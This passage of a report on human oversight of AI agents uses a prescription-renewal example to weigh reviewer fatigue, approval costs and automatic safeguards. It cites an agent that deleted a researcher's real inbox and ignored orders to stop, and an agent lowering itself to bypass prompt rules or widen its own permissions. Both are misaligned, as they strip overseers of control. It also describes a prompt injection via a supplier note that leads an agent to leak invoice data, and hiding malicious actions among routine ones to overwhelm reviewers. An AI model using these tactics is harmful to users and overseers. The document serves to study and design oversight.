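Approval rates also don't show how carefully people review what they approve. According to Anthropic, users accept 97% of requests to run individual commands but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Plans arrive less often and contain more to disagree with, so people may well read them more carefully. But if nearly all the commands are harmless, careful reviewers would approve about 97% of them too. Only the experiment with planted commands shows that many people were approving without reading.

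People are also less involved in harder tasks. In a separate sample of individual tool calls from the company's business customers, people had some part in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. These data cover one supplier, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. Claude itself classified the calls and had no access to any later review in customers' own systems. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, whereas a prescription can't be undone once the patient has taken it.

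### A simulation in which more review does harm

If reviewers tire, sending them more actions could make a service less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with a simulation and 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting files or releasing software. A model scored the risk of each action, and the system sent every action above a chosen score to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action was

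*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

where *ℓ* is the number of requests so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 requests. The chance then falls by two percentage points with each request, until it settles at 20% from the 65th onwards.

With a review capacity of 25, the safest policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let through 42% of the dangerous ones. Sending every action for review let through 57%. When the capacity was doubled to 50, the safest policy sent 72% of actions for review and let through 22% of the dangerous ones, compared with 39% when the reviewer saw everything. Each harmless action sent for review uses up attention that the reviewer may need later for a dangerous one. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. In the simulation, when a policy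 sent most routine actions for review, such an attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 routine actions.

These results come from a simulation, not from measurements of people. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the conclusion follows directly from it. Anthropic's testers also got worse as requests accumulated, but they refused only 17% of dangerous commands even early on, while the simulated reviewer starts out perfect. If real reviewers are that poor when fresh, cutting the number of requests will prevent much less harm than it does in the simulation.

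Staff capacity also limits how much people can review. If a clinician spent two minutes on each of the example's 10,000 daily renewals, the reviews would take 333 hours, or about 42 people working eight-hour shifts. An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much of this work it will save. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For the systems to reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. At the example's volume, that difference would add 960 reviews a day.

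### When a design assumes an attentive person

A safety driver was the safeguard in the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected the pedestrian, a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. The driver looked up only about a second before impact. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

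Uber had weakened this safeguard the previous autumn by cutting the crew of each test car from two people to one. The company recorded video of its drivers, so it could have found out how often they looked away, but its managers rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor protection against complacency as a contributing factor. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zones" for people in this position, who take the blame for failures that others helped cause.

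Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed even though their pilots were paying attention. The MAX had a conventional program, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched up too steeply. In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated wrongly, pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds, which was consistent with FAA guidance. A congressional investigation later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic.

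False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. The NTSB found that Boeing's tests of pilots' responses did not simulate the faulty sensor, which sets off several other alarms at the same time. Before the first crash, the pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS, so the Lion Air crew had to diagnose a system they had no reason to know about. The four-second response time applied to a pilot facing one recognisable fault. A clinician's miss rate would be just as misleading if testers measured it with one obvious error at a time in a quiet room.

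### Loss of skill

Reviewers can also get worse at the task they are checking. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had started using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

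The drop is large enough to worry about, but the study was observational and can't establish that AI caused it. The patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may also have been busier. The study doesn't show whether the effect would last or whether practice without AI would reverse it.

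A similar loss seems plausible for prescriptions. Clinicians who only approved an agent's renewals would get little practice working through full records, and would gradually become worse at noticing what the agent had left out. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who start their careers with such tools may never develop the skill. A reviewer's miss rate could therefore rise over several years even if the agent, the workload and the patients stayed the same.

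### Four conditions for effective oversight

The Uber driver and the MAX pilots both had controls they could use, but having controls was not enough. Passi and Singh set out four conditions for effective oversight, shown here for a clinician who reviews renewals:

- Knowledge: the clinician understands what the agent can do and where it tends to fail, for example with medicines that a hospital has recently stopped.
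- Observation: the clinician can see what the agent did, including the date and source of the kidney test it relied on.
- Control: the clinician can limit what the agent may do and change or refuse an order.
- Timely intervention: the clinician can act before the patient takes the medicine.

Intervention depends on the other three. The MAX pilots lacked knowledge, and the Uber driver's attention lapsed in a car that gave almost no warning. Passi and Singh found that the builders of the agents they observed concentrated on intervention and, to some extent, control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what an agent has done.

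In one case from their fieldwork, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then combine the averages, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer passed the test, and a reviewer who saw only the final figure could not have caught the mistake. The researchers found it only when they examined the procedure.

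But observation can take a lot of time. In another example, five agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer a single question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take half an hour. If a renewal produced a record a tenth as long, reading it would take three minutes, which is more than the two minutes assumed above for the whole review.

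Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents erode the abilities these conditions require. Users have to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time, while plans, tool calls and messages appear faster than anyone can read them. Frequent approval requests encourage quick, habitual answers. As users delegate more of the work, they practise it less and find it harder to tell when the agent has gone wrong. Their approvals may also make later agents worse. If developers train agents on what users approve, and tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce such summaries.

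This is a position paper. Its claims about automation bias and complacency rest on decades of evidence, but the training loop is a hypothesis that nobody has yet observed in agents. Passi also co-wrote *The Oversight Fallacy*, so the two works are not independent. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. Anthropic's usage data show that experienced users do change how they supervise agents. This gives the objection some support but doesn't settle it, because nobody knows whether those users catch more errors as a result.

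### Measuring reviewers in a real service

The participants in the agent experiments described here were members of the public, programmers, paid testers and office staff. None of the experiments tested trained clinicians, pilots or plant operators supervising an agent in safety-critical work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds the same gap across the field, where most research is conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. The radiologists and colonoscopy doctors were professionals, but the AI they used advised them on images and did not carry out a whole investigation. A clinician might do much better than Anthropic's testers because of training and responsibility for the patient, or worse after checking hundreds of correct renewals in a week.

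A prescription renewal service would therefore have to measure its own reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the agent's output and counting how many the reviewers catch. The service would have to send the planted orders through the ordinary queue at the ordinary pace, and the harness would have to block any that a reviewer approved.

A small test gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers missed 10 of 100 planted orders, the true miss rate could be from about 5% to 18%. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to catch 150 planted orders without a miss to show that the rate was below 2%, as the earlier illustration required. If the service planted one in every 500 orders, it could test its reviewers as a group in about a week. But a single clinician who reviewed 240 orders a day would see a planted one only about every second day and would need more than 300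 working days to reach 150, so the service would struggle to tell whether a particular clinician's miss rate was below 2%.

Planting errors can also change how often reviewers miss them. In the illustration, one genuine order in 2,000 is dangerous, so planting one in 500 would make dangerous orders five times as common. Reviewers might become more alert, and the service would then underestimate how many errors they miss once the planting stops. It could avoid this by planting errors permanently, making the test part of the safeguard.

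The faulty orders planted to test reviewers should also resemble the agent's real mistakes. A tenfold overdose is easy to plant and spot, so a better test is an order based on a kidney test whose date has the day and month reversed. No reviewer could catch errors that come from missing records, so those belong in the estimate of the whole service's failure rate.

Between tests, staff can watch for signs that reviewers have stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving at the same rate, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that this tracking amounts to workplace surveillance and that managers might use the data to judge employees' performance. Reviewers who knew the service timed them could also leave each order open for two minutes without reading it.

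## Deciding whether a person must approve: the arguments for and against

An imperfect reviewer can be well worth having, since one who misses one dangerous order in five still stops the other four. But reviewers also block some correct orders and delay every order. Whether a person should have to approve an agent's action before it takes effect depends partly on how these benefits and harms compare, and partly on matters such as responsibility that are hard to measure.

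### What a person may know

People and language models tend to make different kinds of mistakes. A tired clinician may skip a line in a record, while a model may invent a test result. A clinician can therefore catch some of the agent's mistakes, but fewer if they read only what the agent has collected.

Human approval is more useful when the person has information that the system lacks. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on duty when a satellite warning system reported an American nuclear missile, and then four more. Soviet strategy called for immediate retaliation. Petrov judged the warning false because he believed a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. Investigators later found that sunlight on high clouds had triggered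 the warnings.

People remember Petrov because he was right, but one success can't show how often an officer in his position would judge correctly. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators wrongly overrode an automatic safety system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, which started the emergency pumps automatically. The control room had no direct display of the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut the pumps off, and more than a third of the core melted.

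Petrov could check the alarm against ground radar and what he knew of nuclear strategy, whereas the operators had only misleading instruments. The argument from human knowledge therefore applies to reviewers who have a source of information other than the agent, such as a family doctor who remembers that a patient has just had a baby. It does not apply to a clinician who sees only the agent's summary.

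### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, make a broader case for keeping people in control. They rank systems on five levels, from those where the model's output has no effect on what the program does next to those they call fully autonomous, where the agent writes and runs new code beyond any limits set in advance. They consider 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and conclude that the risks to people grow as people give up control.

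On safety, they argue that actions that look harmless individually can cause harm together, and that an agent able to write its own code might get around a guardrail. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared warning systems and found the mistake.

Supporters of fully autonomous AI hope it could compensate for human error or help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people should keep some control over even the most capable AI, and they see no clear benefit in giving up control entirely. This is their judgment of the foreseeable benefits and harms, which the paper does not measure.

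Even if the argument is right, it does not require a person to approve every action. The example agent chooses among tools that its designers built, so it is on the fourth level, below full autonomy. The argument favors systems that keep some human control, which a designer can provide by limiting the tools or letting a person stop the agent. The argument is much stronger against an agent with unrestricted access to a hospital's computers than against one that can only renew an existing dose.

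### Someone to answer for the decision

One argument for requiring a person's approval is that people can be punished in ways an AI agent can't, such as by losing a licence or going to prison. A doctor who could lose a career over a prescription has a reason to be careful when signing it, and the patient knows whom to hold responsible. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because holding a machine accountable does little for justice.

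However, the person who approves an action may have had little control over it. Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone", a term Passi and Singh also use. It protects the technology's reputation while the operator bears the blame, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly with fewer automatic protections than usual. One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze. Much of the news coverage focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on that aircraft. The two junior pilots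 had also spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft more than flying them by hand.

The public can also blame the manufacturer. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. Only the patients' reports of pain could have alerted the technicians, and investigators had traced the fault to the software by the time the press covered the story. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame and does not address legal liability.

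Accountability is therefore a good reason to name, in advance, the people who answer for choosing, testing and running an agent. It is a reason to require a person's approval only if that person has enough time and information to refuse. Patients can complain about the Utah physician whose name appears on renewals that no doctor has reviewed, but the name gives them no extra protection before they take the tablets.

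### Being owed a human judgment

Some people object to an automated decision even if it is correct. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, explains this objection by distinguishing rules from standards. A rule treats everyone who meets a condition alike, while a standard requires someone to weigh a person's circumstances, including any that a rule's author did not foresee. Many people find it dehumanising when an algorithm judges them, and Green accepts a philosophical argument that individual justice requires human judgment where a decision involves ethics and context.

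That doesn't amount to a general right to a human decision, which Green thinks may be inadvisable. Few patients would feel wronged if software checked that their cholesterol tablets had not changed. Deciding whether to stop a treatment that prolongs life but causes great suffering is different, because the answer depends on what the patient values. If the patient is owed a human judgment, someone has to listen to the patient and make one, and a clinician who approves the agent's choice in two minutes hasn't done that.

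### A pause before an irreversible act

Making an irreversible action wait for a person's approval keeps open the choice of whether to take it, which is a strong reason to wait even when the agent is usually right. A clinician can still release a delayed medication order the next day, but can't undo it once the patient has swallowed the tablet.

A pause for human approval is useful only if something can happen during it, such as a laboratory result arriving or a clinician telephoning the patient. If the reviewer only glances at the same summary, the pause adds little but delay. Holding each order for an hour on a timer would also create a pause, without anyone's approval. Failing to act can also have irreversible effects, as when a patient runs out of epilepsy medicine and has a seizure.

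### Decisions that are too fast or too many

Some decisions must be made too quickly for a person to approve them. A protective relay has a fraction of a second to disconnect a damaged power line, and a ship's defenses may have only seconds to stop a missile. Requiring a person to approve each action would keep these systems from responding in time, but people can still control them by deciding beforehand when to switch them on and what they may do.

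Volume is a weaker objection to requiring approval, because it often results from a choice, such as routing 10,000 renewals a day through one agent. Under the assumptions used earlier, checking each of those renewals for two minutes would occupy about 42 clinicians, who then couldn't treat other patients. Where there aren't enough clinicians to do both, requiring approval for every order can leave patients waiting for medicine they should have had.

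### Approval in name only

Requiring a person's approval can give people too much confidence in a bad system. Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that people usually can't do the checking the policies expect of them, and that expecting them to do it makes faulty algorithms seem safe to adopt.

People who review an AI system's output can wrongly accept it or wrongly reject it. Police in London who checked possible matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges who received scores predicting a defendant's behaviour often departed from them, but typically made worse decisions when they did, detaining people whose scores favoured release. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a faulty facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he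 had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Some laws encourage token approval. The European Union's data protection law restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation may be able to avoid the restriction by adding a person who approves everything. To prevent this, some official guidance counts a decision as fully automated if people agree with the machine too often. This test works poorly when the agent is good, because even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of its orders.

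Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show by experiment that people can oversee it, and publish its case and seek democratic approval for it. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, Green would let the algorithm decide mostly or entirely by itself. Where the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In the remaining cases, people should decide by default, with help from the algorithm only if research shows that this help improves their decisions.

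Most of this evidence comes from courts, police forces and welfare offices, and none of it comes from agents. But the objection applies directly to a hospital that buys an agent it doesn't trust and relies on a doctor's approval to make it safe. If the agent is too unreliable to act alone, the hospital needs to measure how well the doctor catches the agent's errors before it can claim that the two are safe together.

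### How people and AI perform together

Experiments can partly answer whether adding a person improves a decision. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, they divided each difference in average performance by the standard deviation, which measures how widely results spread. The result, Hedges' *g*, is 0 if there is no difference and positive if the combination did better.

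| Comparison | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 |
| The same, for choices between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating text, images or other open-ended content | +0.19 (may be chance) |

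People usually did better with AI's help than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. The exception was tasks where people outperformed the AI. On those, the combination did better on average than either alone. Two tasks the researchers cite, which used the same design, show both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In classifying birds, the AI alone again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and people with the AI's advice 90%.

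Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine. If so, human approval is most useful while an agent is worse than its reviewers, and becomes less useful as the agent overtakes them. But the results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor predictor of how well approval would work in any one service.

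In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find studies and extract data from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35), so newer models have not removed the problem. However, only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work themselves, so some errors may remain.

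People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task. Other features of those experiments could explain this, but the result fits the argument about independent information. A clinician who calls the patient while the agent checks for drug interactions adds more than one who rereads the agent's conclusion.

#### Microsoft's diagnosis study

The largest recent gap between AI and doctors comes from a Microsoft study that *Science* published in October 2026. The system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of clinical experts and works towards a diagnosis step by step (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). It correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians, and 80.3% of 325 emergency cases, compared with 46.8% for the physicians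 (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*). The physicians could consult reference materials.

No real patients took part. In Microsoft's earlier work on the same journal cases, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a second language model held the case file and released findings when the doctor or the AI asked for them. A simulated patient like this can't look frightened or forget to mention a symptom. UA.News points out in *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* that the physicians also worked alone, whereas specialists or teams would normally handle such hard cases. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which consenting patients will use the system alongside their normal care.

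The study compared AI with doctors but did not test what happens when a doctor has to approve the AI's diagnosis. A rough calculation shows how approval could do harm. Suppose the AI gets 83 out of 100 of the hard cases right, and the reviewing doctor replaces half of the 17 wrong diagnoses and a tenth of the right ones. If the doctor's own diagnoses are right 36% of the time, the doctor corrects about three errors and introduces about five.

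But the result depends on what the doctor does after disagreeing. If the doctor orders another test or calls a specialist instead of substituting a diagnosis, the five spoiled cases become delays. A reviewer who is worse than the agent on average can still make the service safer if wrongly blocking an action does much less harm than wrongly allowing one. Many of the pooled experiments measured average accuracy, which can't show this because it counts every error equally.

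### A rule for deciding

The comparison depends on six quantities. Let *e* be the chance that the agent proposes a harmful action, *c* the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches, and *H* the average harm each would cause. Let *f* be the share of correct actions that the reviewer wrongly blocks, *B* the average harm per wrongful block, and *D* the average harm per action from waiting for approval.

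Without approval, the expected harm per action is *eH*. With approval, it is *e*(1 − *c*)*H* from the errors that the reviewer misses, plus (1 − *e*)*fB* from correct actions wrongly blocked, plus *D*. Approval helps if the second total is smaller than the first. Subtracting *e*(1 − *c*)*H* from both leaves

*ecH* > (1 − *e*)*fB* + *D*

In words, the harm from the errors caught must exceed the harm from correct actions wrongly blocked plus the harm from delay.

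To apply the rule to the renewal agent, assume that reviewers wrongly block 2% of correct orders, that one in 10,000 of these blocks leads to serious harm, and that waiting for approval seriously harms one patient in 100,000. The table uses the two agents from the earlier illustration. The first proposes one seriously harmful order in every 2,000 renewals, and reviewers catch 80% of these orders. The improved agent proposes one in every 20,000, and reviewers catch only 40%. All these figures are invented.

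| Serious harms per day, at 10,000 renewals | Original agent | Improved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Without approval | 5 | 0.5 |
| Prevented by reviewers | 4 | 0.2 |
| Caused by wrongly blocking correct orders | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Caused by delay | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Net reduction from approval | 3.88 | 0.08 |
| Remaining with approval | 1.12 | 0.42 |

Approval is clearly worthwhile for the original agent. For the improved agent, it prevents about one serious harm every 12 days, but it would do more harm than good if delay harmed one patient in 50,000 instead of one in 100,000. Neither service meets the example's target of at most 0.1 serious harms a day. The rule only compares approval with no approval, so a service can pass it and still be far too dangerous to run.

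Counting the reviewers' time can change whether a person should approve the orders. Reading 10,000 orders a day takes 333 hours. If clinicians could prevent one serious harm for every 100 hours they spent on other patients, they could prevent 3.3 serious harms a day in that time. That is most of the benefit of reviewing the original agent and about 40 times the benefit of reviewing the improved one. An organisation that is short of staff should add these harms to the right-hand side.

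Applying the rule to each kind of order separately also helps. Suppose that 5% of renewals, for the riskiest medicines, account for 80% of the improved agent's harmful orders. Reviewing only those 500 orders would prevent 0.16 serious harms a day and cause less than 0.01 through blocks and delay. Reviewing the other 9,500 would prevent 0.04 and cause 0.11. On balance, requiring approval only for the risky medicines prevents nearly twice as much harm as requiring it for everything, and takes 17 hours a day instead of 333. Clinicians could prevent about as much harm by spending those 17 hours on other work, so the review is worthwhile only if they catch more than 40% of the errors. They might, because harmful orders would be 16 times as common in the shorter queue as in the full one.

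#### What the rule leaves out

The inequality does not include responsibility or the claim that a patient is owed a human judgment. Someone who accepts that claim may want a person to decide even when the calculation favours the agent. They should then be open about how much extra harm that choice is likely to cause, though calculation cannot determine how much is acceptable.

Applying the rule also requires knowing *e*, which nobody does for a new agent. Requiring approval at first can be worthwhile just for the evidence it produces, as long as the reviewers record what they find. This justifies requiring approval for a trial period, and whether to continue it should then depend on the results.

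Averages also don't show how much harm a single fault can do. Ten patients harmed by ten unrelated mistakes count the same as ten harmed by one fault on the same morning, but when one fault is the cause, a reviewer might notice the pattern after the second or third patient and prevent further harm. This is a reason to have some people monitor the orders even where approving each one isn't worth the delay.

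### Which decisions should wait for a person

An agent should wait for approval before acting when there is time to wait, a mistake would be hard to undo, there are few enough actions for someone to read each one properly, and the reviewer has information that the agent did not supply. The last condition is the easiest to overlook. The table applies all four and assumes that any agent allowed to act alone has already met its target in testing.

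| Decision | Time available | If the action is wrong | What a reviewer could add | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a damaged power line | A fraction of a second | Some customers lose power for a while | Nothing in time | The machine, within limits that people set beforehand |
| Renewing cholesterol tablets | Days | Usually easy to correct, though there are many such orders | Little, if the records are complete | The agent, with people checking a sample afterwards |
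| Renewing a drug that prevents clots | Days | A bleed can kill | Recent blood tests, the full record, a call to the patient | The agent proposes and a clinician approves |
| Stopping life-prolonging treatment | Usually days | Irreversible | A conversation about what the patient wants | The patient and clinician, with the agent at most giving information |
| Retaliating against a reported missile attack | Minutes | Irreversible, with enormous loss of life | Other sensors and knowledge of the other side's strategy | People, even though the time is short |

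The last row is an exception to the usual rule about speed, because the harm a false alarm could cause outweighs almost any harm from delay. A ship defending itself against a missile has as little time or less, but a mistaken shot does far less damage than a nuclear war.

Where a system has a safe state, a machine could also be allowed to move the system into that state by itself but need a person's approval to move it out. The operators at Three Mile Island could move the plant away from safety by switching off a safety system that had started correctly. In prescribing, an agent could hold a suspicious order by itself but need a clinician to release it. This works only if a clinician reads the held orders before the patients run out of medicine.

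The hardest cases are those where a mistake would be irreversible and there is time to wait for a person's review, but the reviewer can see only what the agent has written. Requiring a signature in these cases would produce the nominal approval that Green criticises. The service should either give the reviewer the original records and enough time to read them, or not use the agent for these decisions.

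## Combining human review with automatic safeguards

The clinician who approves a renewal doesn't have to be the only safeguard. Designers can also make dangerous actions unavailable to the agent, make its actions easier to undo, block forbidden ones automatically, or hand control to a simpler system. Fatigue doesn't affect these measures, so it makes sense to try them first and save people's attention for the remaining decisions.

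### Keeping dangerous actions out of reach

Restricting an agent's tools limits the harm it can do. In the renewal example, the ordering tool could accept only the number of an existing prescription, with no field for the drug or the dose. The agent might still renew a prescription it should have refused, but it could not raise a dose or order a new medicine, whatever an attacker had written on a label.

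A written instruction gives much weaker protection. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and did not stop when told to. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends enforcing approvals through the system's own controls where possible, because an agent may bypass or forget a rule in its prompt. Pan and colleagues suggest describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted service account, a login that one program uses to access another.

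Limits on an agent's access are pointless if the agent can widen that access itself. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies in allied countries, advises against letting agents change their own permissions. It also recommends keeping logs where the agent can't write to them.

Preventing an agent from taking an action also removes the benefits of that action. When Utah removed flecainide from its trial, patients who take it had to go back to the ordinary queue. This tradeoff is worthwhile if few people need the action or a mistake would be very serious. But the renewal agent has to be able to send orders, so its designers need other ways to limit the damage from mistakes.

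### Making actions smaller, slower and easier to undo

A 30-day supply exposes a patient to a wrong medicine for a third as long as a 90-day supply. But shorter supplies also require three times as many renewals, each of which is another chance to make a mistake, so they help only if something is likely to reveal a mistake before the next renewal.

Holding medication orders for a few hours can help staff find faults that no single order would reveal. Suppose a fault produces ten wrong orders a day. Each may look normal, but if the service holds the day's orders until evening, staff can compare them and may notice that all ten combine the same two drugs. Patients about to run out of medicine would need a faster route.

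The service could also cap the number of daily orders for each medicine. If it normally renews 40 prescriptions a day for a drug and a faulty update makes it approve every request, a cap of 60 limits how many patients the fault can affect before someone investigates. ASD recommends keeping earlier versions of an agent so that staff can return to one that worked, although this doesn't help patients who have already collected their tablets.

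### Interlocks that judge the whole sequence

An interlock checks the orders that the agent still tries to send. To be useful, it needs its own source of information and must block an order when information is missing. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, warns against leaving the classification of risky actions to a language model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent, because an attacker could mislead both. AWS would let a model contribute to the classification but have fixed rules make the final decision.

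Language models also make ordinary mistakes when they sort actions. Yan asked one to label 100 unfamiliar tools from their descriptions. It agreed with people about the main kind of action for 90% of the tools, but matched the full set of action labels for only 69%. The test deliberately included many ambiguous tools, so the model might do better on typical ones. A more basic problem is that a description covers everything a tool can do, so a label based on it can't reflect the specific action the tool is about to take. "Send order" would get the same label for cholesterol tablets as for a drug that prevents clots.

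Checking one action at a time can miss harm that builds up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, and only the file's history reveals the problem.

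One monitor records an agent's actions and tracks which data went into which file, without relying on the agent's own account. It classifies each proposed action as allowed, a violation or unknown. In a test, two small language models each completed 120 runs that contained an attack. Without blocking, 52 runs with one model and 58 with the other ended in a forbidden effect. When the monitor blocked both violations and unknown cases, these numbers fell to 6 and 7, but each model also finished four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

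In a separate check of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, the monitor caught 69 with its memory of the run and only 16 without it. A renewal agent could commit this kind of violation by entering a recent date in the patient's record and then sending an order. An interlock that reads that record would allow the order, so it should get the date from the laboratory or another source the agent can't edit.

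These results came from simulated office work in which the monitor could see everything. When the researchers hid part of the activity, blocking every unknown case lowered the completion rate for harmless runs to 77%. Medical records often have gaps, so a strict interlock could leave many patients waiting. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. A clinician can often get that evidence by ringing the patient or the laboratory.

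### Handing control to something simpler

Blocking an order works because the prescription can wait. A chemical reactor keeps heating while its software computes a response, so blocking a command may not be enough. Engineers can instead use the simplex architecture, which switches control from a capable but unproven controller to a simple, trusted one. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a safe controller that may do little more than stop the system, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers originally developed the design to test new controllers on safety-critical equipment.

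The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent danger. Suppose a vessel becomes dangerous at 200°C, its temperature can rise by at most 2°C a second, the safe controller needs 10 seconds to stop the rise, and the monitor takes a reading every second. The temperature could climb another 22°C after the last acceptable reading, so the monitor has to switch at 178°C. This guarantee holds only if the temperature never rises faster than the engineers assumed. If a blocked pipe let it rise by 4°C a second, the switch would come too late.

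The safe controller can be less capable than the advanced one. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, it only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, so engineers can keep it simple enough to verify. The advanced controller supplies the capability but can act only when the monitor allows it. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for the advice that language models give in industry, notes that a version called Black-Box Simplex works even if nobody can inspect the advanced controller. That makes it a natural candidate for systems that use a language model as the advanced controller.

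The method is harder to apply to agents than to a reactor, because a thermometer can detect overheating but no instrument can detect that an agent has misread a date. Yu and colleagues point out that agents fail through lapses in reasoning or in following a protocol, and they regard adapting the method to such failures as an open question. For the renewal agent, the monitor could respond to visible signs of trouble, such as a run of 60 steps, a missing reply from the model or a sudden rise in blocked orders. A short fixed program would then take over and pass requests to clinicians. It could also authorise a week's supply at the existing dose for medicines that doctors had agreed on beforehand. For a drug that prevents clots, another week at the same dose could be dangerous, so the program might ask a clinician to telephone the patient the same day.

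*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that no single layer of checks can make an agent safe, because different kinds of error become visible at different times. For example, software can check whether a warehouse robot's plan follows the rules before the robot moves, but it can confirm that a door is open only when the robot gets there, and that the robot can stop in time only while it is moving. This position paper makes a persuasive case for several layers, but they may still not be enough, since they may all rely on the same wrong information.

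### Using reviewers where they add most

Reviewers should concentrate on the cases that fixed rules have not already settled, starting with those where a mistake would do the most harm.

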